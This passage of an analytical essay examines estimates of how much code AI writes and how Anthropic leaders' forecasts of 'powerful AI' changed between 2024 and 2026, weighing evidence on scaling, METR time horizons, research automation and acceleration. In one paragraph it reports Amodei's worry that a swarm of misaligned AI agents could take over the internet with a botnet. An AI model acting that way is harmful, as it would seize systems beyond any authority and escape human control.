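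The closest thing to an estimate of AI's share of professional code comes from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that 90 percent of developers in the survey said they used coding agents every week, and that 47 percent of code was AI-generated. Few developers count their lines, so the 47 percent is probably an average of guesses, but it is close to GitHub's figure for pull requests, which comes from records.

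Google and OpenAI have published their own figures. At Google, the AI share of new code had doubled in a year to 50 percent by the fall of 2025 and reached 75 percent by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI also reports 75 percent or more. Both companies sell AI and have the same reasons as Anthropic to favor a high number, and outsiders can't check what they counted.

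Google also provides the clearest evidence that the share of code AI writes differs from the share of the job it does. In October 2026, Google reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Anthropic's index shows a similar pattern.

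Customers divide the work with Claude in much the same way. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic had a model classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. This is roughly what Amodei expected when he said programmers would still specify and design. The sample excludes agents that run without a person in the conversation, so it probably understates how much people leave to Claude.

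### Where the forecast holds

| Reading of the forecast | Around September 2025 | Around March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public code | 0.7 percent of commits, Claude Code only (AI Focus) | About 5 percent of commits, all AI tools (AI Focus) | 32.5 percent of pull requests (Amplifying) |
| Professional code | No good measure | 17 percent of pull requests (GitHub, in EconoTimes) | More than 40 percent of pull requests (GitHub, in EconoTimes); 47 percent of code (JetBrains, in Cross) |
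| Code at Google | 50 percent (The Decoder) | 75 percent (The Decoder) | "Most" production code (Decrypt) |

AI was not writing 90 percent of code by September 10, 2025, on any of the broader readings of the prediction. Google had reached about half, and it had better tools and more reason to use them than most companies. The Information got two estimates from Claude that month, both far below 90 percent. They reflect what people believed at the time more than what was true, but later measurements give no reason to think they were far too low.

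AI was not writing essentially all code by March 10, 2026 either. A month later, AI's share of the code at Google was 75 percent. Agents were starting about a sixth of the pull requests on GitHub. Even if GitHub failed to identify half of the pull requests that agents started, people would still have started about two-thirds of the total.

By the autumn of 2026, the claim that AI writes 90 percent of code was true of Anthropic and many new projects, and may have been true of some other AI companies. It was probably still false of professional code as a whole, where the best estimates are between 40 and 50 percent. These estimates could be much too low, since they rely on guesses and miss AI-written code that isn't labeled as such, but the true share would have to be about twice as high for the claim to hold.

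The gap could close quickly. Between March and September, the ratio of agent-started to human-started pull requests more than tripled, from about 0.2 to 0.67. If it keeps growing at that rate, agents will be starting 90 percent of pull requests by about autumn 2027, two years after Amodei's deadline. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, however. In widely used packages, the share of declared AI commits leveled off after March, which suggests that some areas of software may take much longer.

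Nobody has published a good measure of how much of the code merged into private repositories worldwide, counted in lines, is written by AI. If the forecast was about programmers' jobs, this is the share it most naturally refers to. GitHub is in the best position to measure it, because it hosts private repositories and can see many of the agents working in them. It would need to report lines as well as pull requests, count only merged code, and explain how it counts AI drafts that a person has rewritten.

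## How the forecast of powerful AI was worded from 2024 to 2026

Both deadlines for code have passed, but the forecast of powerful AI is still open. Anthropic's leaders have given several versions of it since October 2024, sometimes stating the earliest date they thought possible and sometimes the date they expected. Journalists, the company and Amodei himself have all at times quoted his earliest date as his expected one.

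### The first three statements

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take "much longer". This forecast, his most cautious, gives no latest date or probability, so only an arrival before 2026 would have contradicted it. He then set timing aside, because the essay was about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, and said he would probably write about it separately. Fifteen months later he still said the subject deserved its own essay.

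In January 2025, he told The Wall Street Journal in Davos that he didn't know whether AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2027. He said it might take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". Being better than almost all humans is a lower standard than being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, so this isn't strictly a forecast of powerful AI.

On February 11, 2025, Amodei gave his first firm upper limit for when powerful AI would arrive, in a statement on the AI summit that governments had just held in Paris. He expected AI to resemble a country of geniuses in a datacenter "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". The early date is about as tentative as it was in his October 2024 essay, but the 2030 limit is new. It is hard to reconcile with the essay's statement that powerful AI could take "much longer", unless he meant only four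 or five years.

### Three versions in five days

Anthropic sent its recommendations to the White House on March 6, 2025, and summarized them in a post on its website. The two texts contain different forecasts.

In the submission, Anthropic wrote that, based on current research trajectories, powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and referred to Amodei's essay for a fuller discussion. In the web post, Anthropic introduced the forecast with "As our CEO Dario Amodei writes" and wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

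The post replaces the submission's "could emerge as soon as" with "we expect" and "will emerge", which turns an earliest date into an expected one and expresses much more confidence. It also shortens the period from "late 2026 or 2027" to "late 2026 or early 2027", so the period ends in about March 2027 instead of December, about nine months earlier.

Amodei had not written this in his essay, which mentions neither late 2026 nor early 2027. The post also leaves out his "could" and "much longer". The submission is closer to the essay, although it too omits "much longer". Perhaps the post was just a careless summary, since the company had nothing obvious to gain from contradicting a document it linked to on the same page.

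In the submission's introduction, Anthropic also told the White House, without hedging, that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which ends on January 20, 2029. This doesn't conflict with "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which gives only an earliest date, but the company didn't explain how it could be certain that powerful AI would be built by 2029.

Four days later, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said it would take "another two years, three years, maybe four years" for AI to reach this level, which means March 2027 to March 2029. He was 70 or 80 percent confident, and said that the technology could also stop where it was and that people would then spend ten years laughing at him. His forecast fits the submission fairly well, except in its degree of certainty, but it does not fit the web post, whose period ends at about the time his begins.

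Dwarkesh Patel nevertheless used the web post's version when he told Amodei in February 2026 that Anthropic had predicted these systems "by late '26 or early '27", and Amodei didn't correct him.

### Forecasts by other leaders

Amodei was less definite in an interview on July 30, 2025. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz suggested that Amodei's sense of urgency came from having a shorter timeline than most people. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, Amodei replied that he wasn't sure and that it was very hard to predict, particularly on the societal side.

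Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more specific forecast in September 2025. He wrote on X that things were "pretty well on track" for the powerful AI described in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which he thought Anthropic or another company could build at the end of 2026 and run in many copies in 2027. He added that there were many reasons it might not happen. His forecast separates building the system from running many copies of it, which most of the other forecasts combine. A company could finish training a model in December 2026 and still need months to find the computers for millions of copies, so the system would have the intellect of powerful AI before it met the whole definition.

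Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and Anthropic's chief scientist, told the Guardian in December 2025 that people would have to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train their own successors. These dates concern automated AI research rather than powerful AI, and automated research could arrive well before it. An AI system could be very good at designing and training models without being able to write an excellent novel or direct a biology laboratory. If automated research then made progress much faster, powerful AI might follow soon afterwards, but Kaplan's dates don't indicate how soon.

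In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that it might be only one or two years until the current generation of AI could build the next one autonomously. He gave the same period for powerful AI in that essay, so the two forecasts are easy to confuse.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has been more guarded. According to The Decoder, she quoted her colleagues on CNBC TV as saying that "the exponential continues until it doesn't". She said the team had wrongly believed every year that the pace couldn't last, but that the company could also be wrong to expect it to continue. Her brother, Dario Amodei, gave a somewhat different account, telling Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

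### Early 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether he stood by his forecast of Nobel-level AI by 2026 or 2027. He answered that it was always hard to know exactly when something would happen, but that he didn't think the forecast would be far off. His answer allowed for some delay, but he didn't say how much.

Amodei put it differently in *The Adolescence of Technology* later that month. In a sentence beginning "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*", he said that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out. He had not used those words in 2024, but they would have been a fair paraphrase then, since 2026 was between 14 and 26 months away. In January 2026, one to two years away meant January 2027 to January 2028. By keeping the interval the same, he made the date about a year later, while presenting the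 forecast as one he had already made.

He hedged the forecast further by saying there was a "strong chance it could be very soon", which is weaker than saying it probably would be. He also warned that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined, and that nothing in the essay was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

Some of the press left out the hedge. Fortune (2026) wrote that, according to the essay, AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", and called this perhaps Amodei's most explicit prediction yet. His statement at the Council on Foreign Relations was more explicit, because it gave a probability and a range of years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the forecast as a "strong belief" about what would happen within a year or two. Semafor kept the hedge and wrote that powerful AI "could be two years away".

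Amodei gave his most detailed forecast to Patel in February. He put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90 percent. He left about 5 percent for disasters that would delay everything, such as an invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. He left another 5 percent for the possibility that AI would not become good enough at work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Later in the interview he raised the ten-year figure to "99%, 95%".

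He had only "a hunch", which he described as "more like a 50/50 thing", that powerful AI would arrive in one to two years, or maybe one to three. That means between February 2027 and February 2028 or 2029.

When Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if it believed its own forecast, Amodei said he had "very high conviction" about the next few years and a hunch about the next one or two. He misremembered writing in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", and said this was still his hunch, though he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. He had actually written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. The company's web post contains the same mistake. In the same interview, he had also given a forecast of one to three years, which excludes almost all of 2026.

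He said that powerful AI did not exist yet, and that if it did, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know. This test is rough, but it helps because the definition has no agreed measure. A company would fail the test if it announced powerful AI and most people did not believe it.

### From June to November 2026

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI's scaling laws continued "for only a year or two longer", powerful AI was likely. Scaling laws are the observed tendency of models to improve steadily as companies train them with more computing power. This implies a date between June 2027 and June 2028, but only if the trend continues, and Amodei did not say how likely that was. For example, if he thought the trend had an 85 percent chance of continuing, and that powerful AI was 80 percent likely if it did, his overall forecast would be at least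 68 percent.

By September he was writing about how to delay powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that companies must slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted his hope that this would buy "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". He didn't say in that sentence when models would otherwise reach those levels, or whether "critical" meant the same as "powerful". In the July 2025 interview, he had been angry at people for calling him a doomer who wanted to slow things down.

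The essay contains one dated forecast about something narrower than powerful AI. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". In his 2024 essay, a similar period of 5 to 10 years began only when powerful AI existed. If he used the same starting point in 2026, he thought powerful AI was almost here, but he may have been summarizing his earlier essay loosely.

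Amodei also seems to have been surprised by the pace of AI progress. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reported his view that the speed of development was a warning sign, and the network described a clip of the interview as Amodei saying he "didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress". In February, however, he had told Patel that progress was roughly what he expected.

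Amodei's most recent essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on November 30. Early on, he refers to a world with many "actors that can build powerful AI". He probably meant companies that will be able to build it, because the sentence is about why their choices matter, but the phrase could also mean that they already can.

According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the essay also describes how Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

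These steps would not delay powerful AI by much. If Anthropic needs three more generations of models to reach it, and each adds six weeks of postponed training and two weeks of waiting, the total delay is 24 weeks, or about five and a half months, and competitors who don't wait could get there first. An industry-wide slowdown that gained the "extra year or two" would matter much more, and would also make the forecast harder to judge. If powerful AI arrived in 2029 after such a slowdown, nobody could be sure whether it would otherwise have arrived in 2027.

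### Whether the expected date moved

The table gives the dates that each statement implies, counting from when Amodei or the company made it.

| Date | Statement | Earliest arrival | Latest arrival | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei) | 2026 | None; "much longer" is possible | "Could" |
| January 2025 | Amodei in Davos, on AI better than almost all humans | About 2027 | Not "a whole bunch longer" | None |
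| February 2025 | Amodei on the Paris summit | 2026 | End of 2030 | "Possibly" for 2026 or 2027; "almost certainly" for 2030 |
| March 6, 2025 | Submission to the White House (Anthropic) | Late 2026 | January 20, 2029 | "Could" for the earliest date; "will" for the latest |
| March 2025 | Web post (Anthropic) | Late 2026 | About March 2027 | "We expect" |
| March 10, 2025 | Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations | March 2027 | March 2029 | 70 or 80 percent |
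| September 2025 | Clark on X | End of 2026 | 2027, for many copies | "Pretty well on track" |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei) | January 2027 | None; "considerably further out" is possible | "Strong chance it could be very soon" |
| February 2026 | Amodei's hunch, in Patel | February 2027 | February 2028 or 2029 | About 50 percent |
| February 2026 | Amodei on the next ten years, in Patel | None | February 2036 | 90 percent, later "99%, 95%" |
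| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) | June 2027 | June 2028 | "Likely", if scaling continues |

Amodei's expected date for powerful AI has barely moved since March 2025. The range he gave at the Council on Foreign Relations that month centered on March 2028. Eleven months later, he gave even odds that it would arrive by February 2028 or 2029, and in June 2026 he thought it likely by mid-2028 if the trend continued. The wait he predicted therefore shortened as time passed, from between two and four years to one or two, whereas many predictions about AI stay the same number of years away.

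Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI slipped from the start of 2026 to early 2027, which is a small failing because he had only said that 2026 was possible. The forecast in Anthropic's March 2025 web post held up much worse. The company said it expected powerful AI by about March 2027, but by February 2026 Amodei was giving even odds for a date one or two years later.

Amodei's range of dates for powerful AI also extended later. In February 2025 he was almost certain that it would arrive by the end of 2030. A year later he put the chance that it would arrive by early 2036 at 90 percent, though he gave a higher figure when he returned to the question.

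A simple model shows how far his February 2026 odds are from the earlier statements. If powerful AI has the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, and an even chance of arriving within m years, then its chance of arriving within t years is

1 − (1/2)^(t/m).

The chance within ten years is 90 percent if m is 3 years, which equals Amodei's first figure, and 97 percent if m is 2 years, which is close to his second. His short-term and long-term odds are therefore consistent, and the same formula gives a chance for each of the earlier deadlines.

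| Deadline | Earlier wording | Chance implied by the February 2026 odds |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2027 | "We expect" (web post) | 23 to 32 percent |
| End of 2027 | "As soon as late 2026 or 2027" (submission) | 35 to 48 percent |
| January 20, 2029 | "Will be built" (submission) | 49 to 64 percent |
| End of 2030 | "Almost certainly" (Paris statement) | 68 to 82 percent |

The figures for 2027 are probably too high, because the model allows for arrival at any time from February 2026, while Amodei's hunch left out the first year. They also predate the acceleration he described in September, which may have made him more confident. But they suggest that in February 2026 he thought powerful AI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027. Anthropic had told the White House that powerful AI "will" arrive by January 2029, but the figures show that its chief executive's odds a year later were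 somewhere between even and two to one.

His odds for early 2029 also seem to have fallen, from 70 or 80 percent in March 2025 to between 50 and 65 percent. The passing of a year doesn't explain the drop, since he had never expected powerful AI in that year. He may have become slightly less optimistic, or he may have been speaking loosely both times.

Amodei didn't describe either of his early 2026 forecasts as a revision. In January he presented the new date as something he had already written, and in February he said that his original hunch still stood. He did admit that he could be off by a year or two, which covers most of the differences between his statements. He has come closest to saying that he misjudged the pace of AI progress in the CBS interview, where he said he had underestimated it.

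## Why Anthropic's leaders expect it so soon, and the objections

Amodei expects powerful AI within a few years. He argues that AI improves steadily as companies use more computing power to train it, and that it has improved fastest at writing code. Because better coding speeds up AI research, he reasons, progress should get faster as AI approaches that level. He makes this argument briefly in *The Adolescence of Technology* and at greater length in his interview with Patel. There is good evidence for the early steps, but little evidence for the conclusion that progress will speed up.

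### From scaling to faster research

Amodei starts from the scaling laws, which he says hold for essentially every mental skill Anthropic can measure. He told Patel he had believed something like this since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven factors: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps producing gains at any scale, and two that keep the calculations numerically stable.

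Companies now train models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Amodei said that RL scales the same way as pretraining. Scores on math contests rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. Anthropic has seen this pattern on a wide variety of tasks. Steady progress therefore requires exponentially more training.

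Amodei told Patel that models had gone from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student and were beginning to do the work of PhDs and professionals, and that they were further ahead in coding. In a passage that Axios quotes, he wrote that if the trend continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. He added that this was not certain, though the trend had held for a decade.

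Coding is probably ahead because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs from real software projects, rose from the low single digits to about the maximum in two years. AI companies build models largely by writing code and running experiments, so a better coding model helps build its successor. In February 2026, Amodei put the total speed-up at 15 to 20 percent and expected it to grow to 25 and then 40 percent.

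Researchers have measured the first step thoroughly, but mostly by how accurately models predict text, which doesn't show when a model will be able to run a laboratory. The comparison with school is an analogy. No exam places a model between college and a PhD, and Amodei grants that the frontier is "a little bit uneven". Benchmarks show the progress in coding, but estimates of how much that progress speeds up AI research vary widely, and nobody can yet know whether the gain will keep compounding until powerful AI arrives.

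The argument also assumes that skills carry over from work that is easy to check to work that isn't. Amodei bases this expectation on the history of pretraining. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on a narrow set of fiction, and models of that kind did poorly on other text. The first model's successor learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalize. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a simple statistical regression it had never seen before. He expects RL to generalize similarly as companies extend it from math contests to code and many other tasks. If it doesn't, AI could become superb at programming but stay mediocre at writing novels.

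### What the time-horizon trend implies

The most popular way to put a date on the argument is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, and METR's main figure uses a success rate of 50 percent. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that.

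Anthropic says time horizons have been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend. The rise from an hour and a half to 12 hours in a year fits that rate, since it is three doublings. The rise in the year before was faster, at about four and a half doublings. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's own newer estimate of a doubling about every 3.5 months.

If the horizon doubles every d months from 12 hours in March 2026, then after t months it is

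12 × 2^(t/d) hours.

A four-month doubling time gives 96 hours in March 2027, or 12 eight-hour working days, and a seven-month doubling time gives 39 hours, or about five. The table adds a two-month doubling time, to show what would happen if progress went twice as fast as the recent trend.

| Doubling time | March 2027 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 39 hours (5 working days) | 96 hours (12 working days) |
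| 4 months | 96 hours (12 working days) | 457 hours (57 working days) |
| 2 months | 768 hours (96 working days) | About 17,400 hours (more than 8 working years) |

The definition of powerful AI covers tasks that take "hours, days, or weeks", and even the slowest trend reaches two working weeks by the end of 2027. Some forecasters expect more, including Ajeya Cotra of METR, who in early 2026 revised her forecast to horizons of 100 hours by the end of that year, according to daily.dev. These forecasts are getting harder to check, because METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

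A model with a 96-hour horizon at a 50 percent success rate is still far from a dependable worker. An employer who assigned it ten 96-hour projects would get about five good results, and would have to check all ten to find out which. Running the model again may not help much. Greenblatt notes that failures come mostly from differences between tasks, so a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

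The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. In late 2025, Greenblatt extrapolated METR's trend to a horizon of 16 hours at 50 percent success by the end of 2026, but only 3 hours at 80 percent. If that ratio holds, a 96-hour horizon shrinks to 18 hours, or about two working days, at 80 percent. An employee who failed a fifth of all two-day tasks would not keep most jobs. Anthropic points out that the trend looks the same at 80 percent reliability, which is true of the growth rate but not of the length of the tasks.

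METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Greenblatt guessed that a model's horizon on engineering tasks inside an AI company was about half its score on METR's tests, which would bring the 96 hours down to 48.

### Greenblatt's milestones for 2026

In a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen during 2026 if Anthropic was right. He used the forecast in the company's web post, which gave the date as late 2026 or early 2027, and put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent.

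He first made the definition easier to test. He defined powerful AI as AI that could run AI research with almost no human help, do nearly all the remote work of a scientific laboratory or company in most fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would consider the forecast clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027.

Since Anthropic had published no milestones, he derived some from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, AI of about this level arrives in September 2027, and he judged that real progress was roughly four months behind. To reach that level by March 2027, events would have to unfold in about 60 percent of the time they take in the scenario.

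| Date | Greenblatt's milestone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI usually completes a day's engineering task; engineers are 1.8 times as fast | Close |
| June 2026 | AI usually completes a two-week task; engineers are almost 3 times as fast | Probably missed on ordinary tasks |
| September 2026 | AI usually completes tasks of many months; engineers are 5 times as fast | Probably missed |
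| October or November 2026 | AI usually builds huge programs from scratch if they are easy to check | Partly met, months early |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | No public evidence of it |

Greenblatt estimated that in October 2025, AI could do tasks of about an hour and a half inside an AI company. Reaching two weeks, or 80 hours, by June would have taken nearly six doublings in eight months, about one every six weeks. By his conversion, Opus 4.6 managed about 6 hours in March. Mythos Preview managed at least 8, but the June milestone was ten times that. By August, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's measured research and development and doing none of it with full autonomy, so the September and December milestones look well out of reach.

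AI did far better on large projects that it can check for itself. In April 2026, Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) that agents in his trials had done what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, starting from instructions that took him an hour or two to write. Claude had also written a C compiler almost entirely on its own. An agent can write tests and keep revising its program until it passes them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. Greenblatt had expected horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's, but found they were around 20 times as long, or perhaps more than 100. However, the quality of the code was low.

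The milestones for engineers' speed are harder to judge. Anthropic's research staff estimated in March that they were producing 4 times as much, which would have put the company ahead of the schedule. Greenblatt evidently doubted this, as he wrote in the title of a later post (listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*) that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if the claim were true.

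Greenblatt assumed that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70 percent. METR's later figures for the autumn of 2026 imply that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by about that much. On Greenblatt's assumption, that would mean Anthropic's engineers were already working ten times as fast. More likely, AI was helping with much besides engineering, or METR's guess about AI's contribution was too high.

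Progress in 2026 has also been faster than Greenblatt expected, though slower than Anthropic's web post implied. He had expected AI to be roughly at the March milestone in December. By June at the latest, Mythos Preview had reached the 16-hour horizon he projected for the end of the year.

So in April Greenblatt roughly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from 15 percent to a little under 30. His median for "AI R&D parity" was early 2031. Parity means the leading company would lose less by firing everyone who works on AI research than by going back to the AI of 2020. Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was early 2030. Greenblatt's median for AI that beats the top experts at all important remote work, which is closer to powerful AI, was 2034, about three and a half years after his median for parity. He warned that these guesses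 were unstable, and that the later milestone would come sooner if the earlier one did.

### Research judgment

When Greenblatt tried to automate small safety-research projects, the biggest obstacle was the agents' poor judgment. They made somewhat bad choices, or thought a result was good when it wasn't. On one difficult AI research task, they spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding new ideas or deciding which to pursue. He thinks AI's judgment is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work alone, and that at the current rate, AI is at least several years from matching the best researchers at choosing expensive experiments.

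Anthropic replies that new ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which the company says Claude does very well. It also argues that even if Claude never develops good judgment, researchers who spend most of their time choosing directions could each guide far more work than before.

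The size of this benefit depends on how much of the work is choosing directions. Anthropic supposes that this share is below 10 percent. If it is 5 percent, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 20 times, however fast Claude does the rest. At 30 percent, the limit is 3.3 times. Greenblatt partly agrees with Anthropic, since he thinks very fast engineers with unremarkable judgment could speed up research a great deal.

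Anthropic also suggests that judgment may be the next skill AI acquires, as it learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. AI has gained new skills often enough to make this plausible, but that doesn't tell us when it might happen.

### Computing power and experiments

If agents can propose a thousand experiments in a day but the company only has enough chips to run ten, proposing them faster adds little. An agent can test a change on a small model with little compute, but finding out whether the change improves a full training run may require a large experiment. Greenblatt thinks this is one of the main reasons the agents' success with easily checked software won't transfer directly to AI research.

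Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give another reason for caution. They combined publicly known training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the resulting models. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models only 3.7 times. If the same is true at the leading companies, agents that invent and test new designs are working on the smaller source of progress, though agents can also help collect and clean data. The experiments were small and covered only pretraining, so they may be weak evidence about current models.

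Anthropic acknowledges that chip production, electricity or the links between chips could hold AI back, and that growth that looks exponential may level off. It considers a stall unlikely because no capability it can measure has slowed down yet. Greenblatt expects growth in computing power to start slowing by about 2029. That is a better reason to doubt forecasts for the 2030s than a forecast for 2027, since companies have already ordered much of the equipment they will use in 2027.

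### Learning on the job

Patel's main objection is that models don't learn from experience as employees do. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. The AI tools he builds for similar tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job and never improve with feedback. He still hires people for this work, even though language models should be best at handling text.

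Amodei answered that a model can learn a lot from what it reads during a task. A million tokens, or pieces of text, might take a person days or weeks to read. A coding agent can read a codebase at once, while a new employee might need six months to understand it. He added that his engineers rarely complain that Claude lacks experience at the company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as a written record of the work, which few other jobs have.

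They also disagreed about how soon models could handle longer texts. Patel said that context length, the amount of text a model can consider at once, had hardly grown for about two years, and that people found models got worse with very long texts. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He thought companies had a good chance of solving continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works, within a year or two. He also thought existing methods might be enough for powerful AI without it.

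Amodei admitted that he didn't know this for sure. Patel's objection matters under Amodei's definition, because an AI that does every remote task better than the most capable people would have to learn an unfamiliar job at least as well as a good new employee. Better reading and broader knowledge could make up for weaker learning in many jobs, but Patel's editors rely on preferences that nobody has written down.

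### Slow adoption

Another common objection is that companies take years to change how they work. Amodei accepts this and separates the growth of AI's abilities from its spread through the economy, which he thinks will be fast but not instant. Even Claude Code, which takes a developer minutes to install, has to pass legal and security checks at a large company, and someone has to explain it to 3,000 developers. He told Patel that powerful AI might take one or two years, or even five, to bring in trillions of dollars in revenue, though he doubted it would take five.

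Patel suspected that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that models can't do the work. If models could do what employees do, he argued, companies should find them easier to take on than people. An AI can read a company's messages in minutes, and a firm that likes one copy can add as many more as it wants without the risk of hiring a stranger. AI companies are the best place to test the two explanations, because they have every reason to adopt the tools at once. People there still direct most of the work, so slow adoption can't be the whole explanation.

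Amodei's separation of AI progress from adoption is also incomplete, because revenue pays for computing power. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and the company has to order data centers a year or two ahead. Amodei said that if he ordered $1 trillion of computing power a year for the end of 2027 and revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, the company would go bankrupt. He therefore orders less. If customers adopt AI slowly, Anthropic can afford fewer chips, and by his scaling argument its models will improve more slowly.

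### Whether progress is already accelerating

The last step of Amodei's argument is that AI progress will speed up as AI does more of the research. The most striking evidence of a speed-up comes from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code.

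Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that, at the very least, this counts against the idea that pretraining has stopped producing gains.

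It is much weaker evidence that AI caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If a company solved an old problem and used two years of saved-up improvements on much larger computers, its models' loss would drop suddenly even if people had done all the research.

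Loss is also an incomplete guide to ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and noted that the measure leaves out RL. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of RL. Loss may also now be changing without a matching change in ability. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two capability indices show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss, and that METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

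The indices did speed up earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That was too early for coding agents to be the cause, but it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train with more RL to work through a problem before answering. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration. On that measure, models get only five attempts at a program and no outside tools, and recent RL training has not focused on those conditions.

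Progress in Anthropic's models sped up later. METR estimates that their scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny. Lorica writes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speedup, but that it thinks factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

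The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but neither company has sped up twice. If large-scale RL for reasoning caused the first change, it could also have caused the second by reaching Anthropic later. Progress would then be faster than before but would not keep accelerating.

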